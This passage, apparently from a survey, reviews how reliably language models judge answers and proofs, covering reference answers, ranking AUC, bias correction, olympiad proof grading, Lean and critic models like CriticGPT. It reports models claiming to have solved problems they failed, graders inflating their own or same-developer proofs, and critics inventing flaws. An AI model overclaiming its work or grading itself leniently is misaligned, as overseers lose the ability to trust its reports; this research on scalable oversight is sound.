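| Yi 1.5 34B | no | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did worse on the questions it couldn't answer. GPT-4o chose the right response in about 89% of pairs when it could answer the question and in about 65% when it couldn't. Phi-4 did slightly worse than chance on the questions it couldn't answer. This drop may not show in a judge's overall agreement, because a strong judge can answer most of the questions in a typical test.

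The reference answers are good evidence that GPT-4o graded poorly on questions it had got wrong mainly because it lacked the right answer, rather than because those questions are harder for any judge to grade. Giving it an expert's answer raised its kappa on pairs from 0.30 to 0.83, with the same questions and responses. The single-response figures are harder to interpret, because kappa tends to be low when nearly all the responses are wrong, as they may well be on questions the strongest model got wrong. The pairs avoid this problem, since each contains one right response and one wrong one.

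A good reference can matter more than a better judge. Given the experts' answers, Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, marked single responses with a kappa of about 0.55 whether or not it could answer the question. GPT-4o without a reference scored 0.46 on the questions it could answer and 0.16 on the rest. On pairs, the advantage was confined to the questions a judge couldn't answer, where Qwen scored 0.63 to GPT-4o's 0.30. (Each judge has its own list of such questions, so the comparison is approximate.)

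A judge can also answer the question itself and use that answer as the reference. When judges compared pairs of answers, this helped every judge on questions it had answered correctly, but it lowered GPT-4o's kappa from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had answered wrongly. Commit-first judging is a stricter version of this, in which the judge commits to its own answer before using the candidate answer and accepts the candidate only if the two match.

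Who writes the reference doesn't seem to matter much, as long as it is right. GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as the experts' once humans had confirmed that they were correct. Wrong references made judges reject correct responses, and a slightly wrong reference could be worse than an unrelated one or none at all. MT-Bench was published with reference answers written by GPT-4, and 15 of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues checked were wrong or inconsistent. One of them gives the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 and concludes that its corners lie on a straight line.

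The analysts and the judges worked from the same expert answers, which probably raised the agreement somewhat, and an error in one of those answers could mislead both. The judges are also models from 2024. A current model would know more of the answers, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it to be any better at grading responses to the questions it still could not answer.

### Ranking answers when few of them are right

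A question that a model answers correctly once in ten attempts is different from one it never gets right. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured judging against how often a model solves each question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered each question 16 times, or up to 128 times if right answers were scarce, and gave a written explanation with each answer. The share of right answers only approximates the model's solve rate on that question, partly because the prompt asked the model to consider a different answer option on each attempt, though it was free to choose another.

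The same model then ranked candidate explanations in sets of eight, without being shown which option each had chosen. The main analysis covers 15,336 questions from four tests, covering subjects including graduate-level science, medicine and murder mysteries. Rankings are scored by *ranking AUC*, the probability that the judge places a randomly chosen right candidate above a randomly chosen wrong one from the same set. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5 on average. If a set has one right candidate and seven wrong ones, an AUC of 0.7 means that the judge ranks about two wrong ones above the right one on average.

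On the questions with the fewest right answers, the AUC was below 0.5. Random scoring would give 0.5, so the explanations for wrong answers must have been more convincing than those for right ones. When DeepSeek nearly always gets a question wrong, it may be making one plausible mistake and explaining it fluently, while its few right answers are lucky guesses with poor explanations. Ji and colleagues counted a candidate as right if its final answer was right, however poor the reasoning, so the judge could assess the reasoning fairly and still rank a wrong answer first.

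The AUC rose along an S-shaped curve as the share of right answers increased. Each curve's *half-rise point* is the share of right answers at which the AUC is halfway between 0.5 and its upper limit. It was 14.7% for the four tests together. On Humanity's Last Exam, the expert-level questions on which self-review had helped so little, it was 28.6% for multiple-choice questions and 36.9% for open ones. So if a model gets a question right on one attempt in five, its AUC is past the halfway point on the ordinary tests but below it on the expert questions.

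A judge at the half-rise point of its curve can still be unreliable. If the curve levels off at 0.9, the AUC at that point is 0.7, so the judge puts three pairs in ten in the wrong order. The curves fit averages over narrow bands of questions, so they are a poor guide to how a judge will do on any single question.

To test whether the judge ranks better only because it sees more right explanations and notices that they agree, the researchers gave it exactly two right and six wrong candidates on each of 12,184 questions. The AUC still rose with the share of right answers among all the attempts, with a half-rise point of 12.2%, so seeing more right candidates can't fully explain the better ranking. However, the control didn't fix how many of the six wrong candidates gave the same wrong answer. They may agree more often on hard questions, which would make the mistake look better supported.

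### Does the judge fail because it can't solve the problem?

The curve fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. In the main test, the same model wrote and judged the answers, so a low share of right answers could reflect a hard question, an ignorant judge or unconvincing explanations of the right answer, and usually reflects all three. The researchers never varied the judge's knowledge alone, whereas Krumdick and colleagues did so by supplying reference answers.

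Changing the models gave mixed results. When Mimo v2.5 ranked DeepSeek's explanations, Mimo's AUC also rose with DeepSeek's share of right answers. But when DeepSeek ranked answers that Mimo had written with reasoning switched off, the curve was almost flat. With Mimo's reasoning switched on, the curve was steep again, although DeepSeek's average AUC was 0.849 in both cases.

The prompts may explain the flat curve. If Mimo without reasoning tended to argue for whichever option the prompt told it to consider, the difficulty of the question would have little effect on how often it was right. A majority vote over 16 of these answers was right only 20.3% of the time, which fits that explanation. The answer DeepSeek picked from the same set was right 57.7% of the time.

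In a smaller experiment, the researchers took 713 sets in which wrong answers outnumbered right ones and varied what the judge could see. It scored 0.684 with both the answers and the explanations, and 0.654 with the answers alone, so the explanations added little to what it could do by comparing the answers with its own knowledge of the question. Zhou and colleagues had also found judges solving the problem themselves. In the smaller experiment, attaching explanations to the wrong answers lowered the score to 0.482, so the explanations did affect its judgements.

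### What a judge adds to a vote

Several of the self-correction studies made no comparison with a majority vote. Ji and colleagues did, by applying different selection rules to 81,390 stored sets of eight answers. A single answer was right 42.5% of the time, the majority answer 63.8%, and the judge's top-ranked answer 69.0%. The best rules combined votes with the judge's ranking and were right about 70.9% of the time.

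The combined rule gives each answer a weight that depends on its place in the ranking, and then adds up the weights behind each option. If *i* is the number of candidates ranked above it, an answer in a set of eight gets

weight = (8 − i)^t.

At t = 0 every answer counts equally, so the result is a majority vote. At t = 5 the top answer outweighs the other seven together, so the judge alone decides. At t = 2 the weights are 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. Two right answers at the top, with a combined weight of 113, would then beat six wrong ones that all agree, with a combined weight of 91. One right answer at the top would lose to seven wrong ones that agree. Values of t from 2 to 4 all gave nearly the same accuracy.

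The judge helped most on questions where between 12.5% and 62.5% of attempts were right. Its top choice beat the majority vote by 7.9 percentage points on those questions, and by 6.0 points where fewer attempts were right. Where more were right, it did 3.2 points worse than the vote. The judge could improve on the vote on the hardest questions despite its poor rankings because a vote almost never selects a rare right answer, so a judge can beat it by finding one occasionally.

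The judge's advantage over the vote shrank as the number of answers grew, because the vote improved. With two answers, the judge's choice was 13.5 points more accurate than the vote, but with 16 there was no clear difference. The prompts probably made voting look worse than it would in ordinary use, since they encouraged the model to consider options it might otherwise have ignored. The judge's 7-point advantage over a vote of eight answers may therefore be smaller in ordinary use.

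### How the benefit of checking varies with size and subject

The generation-verification gap, unlike agreement with experts, depends both on how well a model checks its answers and on how hard its mistakes are to catch. Song and colleagues measured it in 2024 on pretrained models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model answered every question 128 times and then checked each answer once.

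The smallest models gained almost nothing on mathematics, and some lost accuracy, even though they solved a fair number of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap (the gain divided by the room left for improvement) grew with training compute, at least when the model explained its reasoning before giving a score. The absolute gap (the gain itself) showed no such trend.

A larger checker produced a larger gain when the same model wrote the answers. With the checker held fixed, the gain was smaller when a stronger model wrote the answers, because its mistakes were harder to detect. This is a problem for anyone who wants an older model to grade a newer one.

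The kind of task made as much difference as model size. The table gives results for three sizes of Qwen2 on trivia questions and 4×4 sudoku puzzles.

| Model | Trivia, right before filtering | Trivia, gain in points | Sudoku, right before filtering | Sudoku, gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

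The largest model nearly tripled its sudoku score by checking its own answers. The smaller models gained nothing, although checking a sudoku solution looks easy to a person. No model gained as much as one point on trivia. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it, so a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.

### Recognising a fact before being able to recall it

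Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that this is only partly true. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a disease that doesn't exist, so no model could have seen them before. They trained eight models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. As training went on, they tested whether each model could state the fact, accept it when it was offered, and reject a false version.

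All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. During later training on unrelated facts, their recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. A model can therefore, for a period, judge an answer it could not have given.

A similar pattern appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. The researchers asked these models about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise the answers about the most obscure facts. They recognised more answers than they recalled about better-known facts, and did both for the best-known ones. Asking the models to reason more made little difference to how often they recalled an answer.

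For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If two people claim different scores and one is right, the model would accept only the correct claim about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the false claim about 2% of the time (0.20 × 0.12). Otherwise it would accept both or neither.

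But when nine claims in ten are true, the same checker is less accurate than simply accepting every claim. It labels 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.88, or about 81%, of the claims correctly, while accepting them all would be right 90% of the time. Davidson and colleagues include this comparison in their measure of checking, which gives credit only for accuracy above what always giving the more common verdict would achieve.

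These results are compatible with the lack of a gain on trivia. Song and colleagues had the model filter its own answers, which can help only if those answers include the right one. A model that can recognise a fact but not recall it may never produce the right answer. Its wrong answers are also ones it already treated as plausible, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied both the true and the false claims. A judge that grades other models' work is in a better position than one that filters its own, if some of those models give the right answer.

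False claims that were once true, or nearly true, are harder for models to reject. After training on a new version of one of the invented facts, the models began to state it but still accepted the old one. They had not been trained on any sentence stating that the old version was wrong. Similarly, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were less likely to reject the wrong song for a position in the American music charts if it had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was picked at random from the top ten. A model acting as a judge may therefore accept an outdated legal rule or medical guideline even if it would give the current one when asked.

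### Law, diet and mental health

Finance questions with a single right answer are well suited to grading against a reference answer. Much expert work is open-ended, and the evidence for it is thinner. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions on the law and a written judgment on a case, which candidates have two hours to write. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, took the exam with and without a search system that supplied legal texts.

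The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. The official committee marked the models' written judgments, and its marks often differed from those given by language models. The researchers' own trials on five past exams had given fairly satisfactory results, but these did not predict the real exam results well.

The judge normally has a reference answer here, but that may help less with a legal judgment than with a calculation. Two good judgments can rest on different arguments, and a bad one can reach the right result while citing a provision that doesn't support it. The researchers found wrong citations and weak arguments, among other faults, in the models' work, and a reference with different arguments won't reveal all of them. But the written exam covered a single case, so the comparison can't provide an error rate, and the paper's title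 claims more than one case can support.

An earlier test by Szymanski and colleagues (2024), in dietetics and mental health, was also small. According to Krumdick and colleagues, it found moderate agreement between GPT-4 and experts on 25 questions. These tests are a reason to check a judge against specialists in each new field, but they can't show how large its errors will be.

### Correcting a judge's average with a few expert labels

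Someone who only wants to know how often a model is right doesn't need every verdict to be correct. Its average can be repaired, as Lee and colleagues did by estimating the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. There is an even simpler method, which Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, analyse in detail. Experts mark a small sample, the judge marks the same sample and a much larger one, and

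estimated accuracy = judge's average on the large sample + (experts' average − judge's average on the small sample).

Suppose a judge accepts 56% of 10,000 answers. On a separate sample of 200, experts accept 60% and the judge accepts 55%. The judge seems to be 5 points too strict, so we estimate that experts would accept 61% of the 10,000 answers. This method is right on average however biased the judge is, because the bias affects both of the judge's acceptance rates and cancels out.

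Experimenters have to measure the correction separately for each model they test, because the same judge can overrate a weak model and underrate a strong one. The judge's true-positive and false-positive rates can also differ between models.

The bias can even reverse a ranking. A judge might grade yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, which are right 80% of the time. If newer models are right wherever the judge is right and also on some further questions, they lose a mark on each further question because they disagree with the judge. A model with a true accuracy of 85% then scores 95%, and one with a true accuracy of 95% scores 85%. Real cases are less extreme. When Dorner and colleagues ranked the ten best models using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of a widely used general-knowledge test, the order changed a great deal but did not reverse.

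### Why the judge can't save more than half of the labels

The correction makes the estimate unbiased, but it still depends on the small expert sample, so it can be imprecise. What the judge contributes depends on how closely its verdicts follow the experts' from one answer to the next. Dorner and colleagues measure this by the correlation ρ between them. They show that even with an unlimited supply of free verdicts, the best unbiased method makes *n* expert labels worth at most

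n / (1 − ρ²)

labels. Put another way, the largest share of labels that the judge can save is ρ². (The result covers methods that use only the verdicts and labels, and not the content of the questions.)

Their main theorem shows that if a judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the judge can save at most half of the labels. This condition is easy to meet when the tested model is strong. If the model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer also agrees with the truth 90% of the time. A judge with 90% agreement or less therefore does no better than accepting everything, and it makes at least as many mistakes as the model it is grading.

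The actual saving is often smaller. If the judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, whose verdicts are right 80% of the time, grades a model that is also right 80% of the time, ρ² is about 0.26. Combined with the judge's verdicts, 100 expert labels then give as precise an estimate as 136 expert labels alone. For a model that is right 60% of the time, ρ² is 0.35, and 100 labels are equivalent to 154. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings of more than half, and only when one of the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

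The theorem assumes that judging is about as hard as answering. Where checking is much easier, a judge can grade correctly more often than the tested model answers correctly, even if the judge is worse at the task itself, and the limit no longer applies. Giving the judge a reference answer can have the same effect. Experts have to write or verify the reference, but it can be reused for every model that answers the question, whereas correcting a judge's bias requires new labels for each model.

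Judges are worse on questions they can't answer, so a single correction for a whole test also hides differences within it. Shen and colleagues build the judge's two error rates into their estimate and let those rates differ between groups of answers. It would be natural to group the answers by whether the judge can answer the question itself, but an experimenter needs reference answers to find that out.

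## Models checking mathematical proofs

In one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for high-school students, contestants were given a sum that depends on two whole numbers, k and n, and had to find which values of k make it divisible by n + 1 for every n. The answer is the even numbers. A contestant who tries a few values, notices the pattern and writes "the even numbers" has the right answer but no proof. QwQ, a reasoning model, worked out that all even numbers have the property but gave the wrong final answer, 2. The final answer doesn't show how good the argument is in either case, so a judge has to follow the argument itself.

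Everything needed to check a proof should be on the page, but seeing whether a step follows can take as much knowledge as finding the step.

### Model graders at the mathematical olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had eleven reasoning models attempt each of the six USAMO problems four times, within hours or months of the problems' release. Four people with experience of national olympiad teams or their selection marked the proofs, two for each problem. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven averaged 2 or less. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have solved it.

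The researchers then gave the same proofs to three model graders. Each grader received the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked answer.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human graders | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
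| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| Average of all eleven | 4.6 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 9.4 |

On average, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 gave the proofs about four times as many points as the human graders did. The gap was largest when o3-mini marked its own proofs, giving them 22 times as many points as the humans did. o3-mini also gave its highest score to QwQ, which the humans had ranked near the bottom. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ's simpler solutions were easier for the model graders to interpret.

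A reference answer made even weak judges fairly useful on the finance questions in the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues. Here the judges had a full reference solution and still failed. A judge can check a number directly against a reference, but a sound proof can differ from the reference at every step, and a flawed one can closely resemble it.

Of the three graders, o4-mini gave the grades closest to the humans' and was also the best at solving the problems. This fits the idea that judging depends on prior competence, though three graders are too few to establish it. By the paper's figures, o4-mini overrated the four models from its own developer, OpenAI, by about 8.5 points on average and the other seven by about 2.8.

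### Training a checker on expert grades

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a better grader in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They had observed that models trained to reach right final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof and had one of their models write candidate proofs. Mathematical experts then graded a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

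They trained the checker by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of a proof, list its faults and end with a grade. Leaving aside a requirement about format, the reward was

reward = 1 − |checker's grade − expert's grade|.

A checker that correctly gives a bad proof 0 gets the full reward under this scheme even if it invented the fault it reports. The researchers therefore had experts grade the checker's analyses as well, and used those grades to train a second checker to assess whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade. Multiplying the first checker's reward by this assessment raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed about as accurate as before. However, the second checker also measured this improvement, and a model trained on a grader's scores tends to score better with that grader, so the figure of 0.96 may be too high.

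The team next trained a prover, a model that writes proofs. Before this training, a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to declare it correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. The prover's reward therefore included a payment for honest self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × (checker's grade for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-grade) × (quality of the self-analysis).

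If the self-analysis is otherwise faultless, the reward works out as follows.

| Checker's grade for the proof | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a proof is fatally flawed, the prover earns 0.24 for admitting failure and nothing for claiming success. These rewards still encourage it to make its best guess rather than to be cautious. If the prover thinks its proof is correct with probability q and fatally flawed otherwise, claiming success earns q on average and admitting failure earns 0.24 + 0.52q, so claiming success earns more when q is above 0.5. A self-grade of 1 therefore need not mean that the prover is nearly certain.

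### Labelling harder proofs without experts

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler, and the checker needed new graded examples to keep up. Expert grading was slow, so Shao and colleagues automated it in three steps:

1. The checker writes many independent analyses of a new proof.
2. The second checker reviews each analysis that reports a fault, several times over. The analysis stands if most of the reviews confirm it.
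3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade stand, the proof receives that grade. If no reported fault survives, the proof counts as correct. The researchers discard the remaining cases or send them to experts.

This procedure can catch a wrong answer that a majority vote would usually accept, because a few confirmed faults outweigh any number of clean reports. If the checker detects a particular flaw in only 5% of its readings, the chance that 64 independent readings all miss it is 0.95^64, or just under 4%. The second checker keeps false alarms from accumulating the way they did in the loop by Samanta and colleagues, and confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. But if the first checker lacks the knowledge to detect a flaw, it will miss it in every reading.

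In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels fully replaced human ones. Experts had supplied the original grades for proofs and analyses. In quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, though the paper gives no error rate for them.

Experts also graded the final results. For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and repeatedly rewrote the best ones in response to the reported faults. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all the checks, and on the others the model usually identified the real faults in its own work.

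Those results are the strongest because people marked the proofs. The paper also reports steady gains from self-revision on 31 other olympiad problems, but the trained checker marked those proofs. All of this evidence comes from contest mathematics, the same kind of material the experts had used to train the checker.

### Checking and revising with an ordinary model

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got a similar result on the 2025 IMO without any training. They used a single off-the-shelf model, which writes a solution, then reviews and improves it. In a separate call, the same model grades the solution step by step, with instructions to report faults but not repair them. The grading report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the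 reasoning is incomplete. The model can then review the report and delete mistaken complaints before it revises the solution and submits it for grading again. The procedure accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times, and stops if serious faults keep appearing.

The procedure solved five of the six problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 in all the roles. In an earlier test by MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contests, the same models wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked the best one. They scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. MathArena also ran the full procedure on a 2025 contest for university students, where it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

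It is hard to say how much of this gain came from the checking, because the procedure also gave the model more tokens for reasoning. Gemini used nearly all of its 32,768-token allowance on the first draft, which was usually poor, and the drafts improved noticeably in the second step, before the grader had seen them. The researchers did not run the procedure without the grader or measure the grader's error rates. They report from experience that it seldom misses critical errors but sometimes objects to steps that a mathematician would consider trivial.

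Choosing among 32 finished proofs can't help if all 32 are flawed, but revising a nearly correct proof in response to a fault report can make it correct. When first drafts are poor, there is also little for a review to make worse. All three models still failed to solve Problem 6. Gemini's attempt relied on a false claim about where tiles could lie on a grid.

### What developers believed and what experts found

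Contest problems have known solutions and are meant for talented teenagers or undergraduates. In research, few people may be able to judge a proof. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions that had come up in their own work. They had already answered each one in about five pages or less, but kept the answers off the internet until a week later. They argue that only human experts can currently grade answers to such questions, because a question may have several valid proofs.

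OpenAI tried all ten First Proof problems with an unreleased model. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026), published six days after the company shared its attempts, reports that OpenAI at first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind because of the official commentary and outside analysis. The company still thought at least five other proofs had a high chance of being right. If it had been equally confident about those five from the start, one in six of its favoured proofs was wrong. Nobody formally graded this round, so the assessment of the five relied on informal expert feedback.

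These attempts had already been through some checking. OpenAI staff suggested when to retry a strategy, asked for clearer arguments after experts had commented, and sometimes picked the best of several attempts. They also used ChatGPT to help verify some proofs, but OpenAI doesn't say which ones.

The organisers ran the grading themselves in the next round, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Thirty specialists refereed 39 proofs from four AI systems without knowing which system had written which, and at least two referees read each proof. A proof passed if any errors were so easy to fix that the referee would trust another specialist to correct them without a further check. At least one system passed on each of seven of the ten problems, but no system made substantial progress on one of the other three. One proof impressed the referees with an approach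 that was new to them.

The referees repeatedly found proofs that were meticulous on routine parts but rushed on the hardest steps, which sometimes rested on "standard arguments" or on papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Three of the systems tried to check their own citations but still missed many faulty ones. A judge working outside its field is especially likely to miss such gaps, because it can't tell whether the standard argument covers the case, and the step is stated confidently in an otherwise careful text.

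A model can sometimes find such an error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a checker on two research-level proofs by an AI system called Aletheia, one of which contained a well-hidden fatal error. The checker rejected the flawed proof in nine runs out of ten. In the other run, it marked the faulty step as valid without examining it carefully. It raised two objections to the valid proof, then withdrew them after looking up more of the literature. But ten runs on one flawed proof are too few to rule out that the checker would accept such a proof as often as 45% of the time, and the researchers had shortened that proof to isolate the error.

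### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that results without a formal, computer-checked proof could contain errors. A day later, it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, as reported in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error broke a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims.

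Seventeen manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that share depends on how much people have checked, so it is not an estimate of the error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his speciality. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve.

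A checker's acceptances are less reliable when correct proofs are rare. If only 400 of 4,000 proofs were correct, a checker that accepted all of those and 1% of the rest would still pass 36 wrong ones, about one in twelve of the proofs it accepted. A checker's error rates are also hard to measure on open problems, because few of the answers are known.

### What a formal proof settles

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, largely removes the need for someone competent to judge the argument. Someone writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean, then a proof in which every step must follow by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or results already proved. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, however plausible it looks. Authors can leave a gap by writing the placeholder "sorry", but Lean flags it and anyone can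 search for it. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's formal proofs of ten results released in August 2026 contained no such placeholders.

The kernel checks proofs much as short programs reliably checked GPT-4's puzzle answers in 2023. Its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how well they understood it. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini wrote an ordinary proof of a result in plasma physics and Claude turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. The kernel then guaranteed the proof's correctness in a way neither model could. Barring a bug in the kernel or an extra assumption added as an axiom, its false-positive rate is zero for the statement it was given.

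But the kernel can't check whether that statement is the one the author meant. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A translator who forgets such conventions can prove a different theorem from the intended one. A translator can also add conditions that nothing satisfies, and then any conclusion follows. The kernel would accept both proofs. A person or model still has to compare the definitions and the theorem with the original, which requires knowledge of the field but usually much less reading than checking the full proof.

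A formal proof may also fail to match the written one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem may well be proved, but the written argument has not been formally checked. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation of every text from ordinary language into Lean, though this doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice.

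A correct proof can also be of little use to its readers. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it.

Two claims from November 2026, both listed in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), show how much the remaining work can vary. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that has been open since 1859. He released a short note and a Lean proof of reportedly 17 million lines. Nobody could read all of that, but the hypothesis is short and familiar, so experts can readily check that the formal statement is correct and rely on Lean's kernel to check the proof. His other claim concerns a version of the Navier–Stokes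 problem with no outside force on the fluid. It comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but part of the proof relies on numerical computation that he had not released, so other mathematicians could not yet check the whole argument.

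## Critics and debaters advising a judge who knows less

Work outside mathematics can rarely be formally proved correct, so people and weaker models often have to judge work they could not have produced. Researchers call this the problem of *scalable oversight*. One proposed remedy is to give the judge an adviser that points out faults.

A fault can be much easier to confirm than to find. A wrong solution with 100 steps may contain only one error, and a judge working alone has to check every step, but a critic can tell the judge which one to check. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, give an example from programming. A program should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it tests only whether the file's path begins with those characters. Their critic, a model called CriticGPT, pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also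 pass. A reader who would not have noticed this can confirm it in seconds, because "/safedir2/passwords" begins with "/safedir" but lies outside the folder.

One confirmed fault can be enough for the judge to reject an answer, but no single remark from the critic can show that an answer is right. If the critic finds no faults, the judge has to trust that it searched well.

The benefit also depends on whether the judge can tell real faults from imaginary ones. Suppose a critic names the flaw in a wrong answer with probability *d*, and reports an imaginary flaw in a correct answer with probability *h*. The judge believes a real flaw with probability *v* and an imaginary one with probability *u*. It rejects any answer in which it believes a reported flaw, and otherwise keeps to its own verdict. If these events are independent, then

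new FPR = FPR × (1 − d·v)

new TPR = TPR × (1 − h·u).

In a field where only 10% of answers are correct, 31% of the answers accepted by the earlier judge (TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2) are correct. Adding a critic with d = 0.8 and h = 0.5 raises that share to 60% if the judge can usually check a reported flaw (v = 0.9, u = 0.1), but only to 36% if the judge believes half of all reports whether or not the flaw is real (v = u = 0.5). A judge of the latter kind would gain nothing from a critic that reported flaws equally often in right and wrong answers.

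### OpenAI's CriticGPT

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that McAleese and colleagues trained at OpenAI to find faults in Python programs written by ChatGPT. To get programs with known bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

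Contractors then compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. They could see the description of the bug, and they rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it caught the bug, missed other serious problems or invented any. The researchers trained another model to predict the overall ratings and used its predictions as the reward for training CriticGPT.

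The human critiques came from the same pool of contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On the inserted bugs, raters preferred the model critiques more than 80% of the time, and the models caught many more bugs than the contractors did. On mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' weaker performance mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries.

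But CriticGPT invented problems far more often than people did, although less often than ChatGPT. The researchers also tested teams in which a contractor could delete, edit or add to CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false comments. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time.

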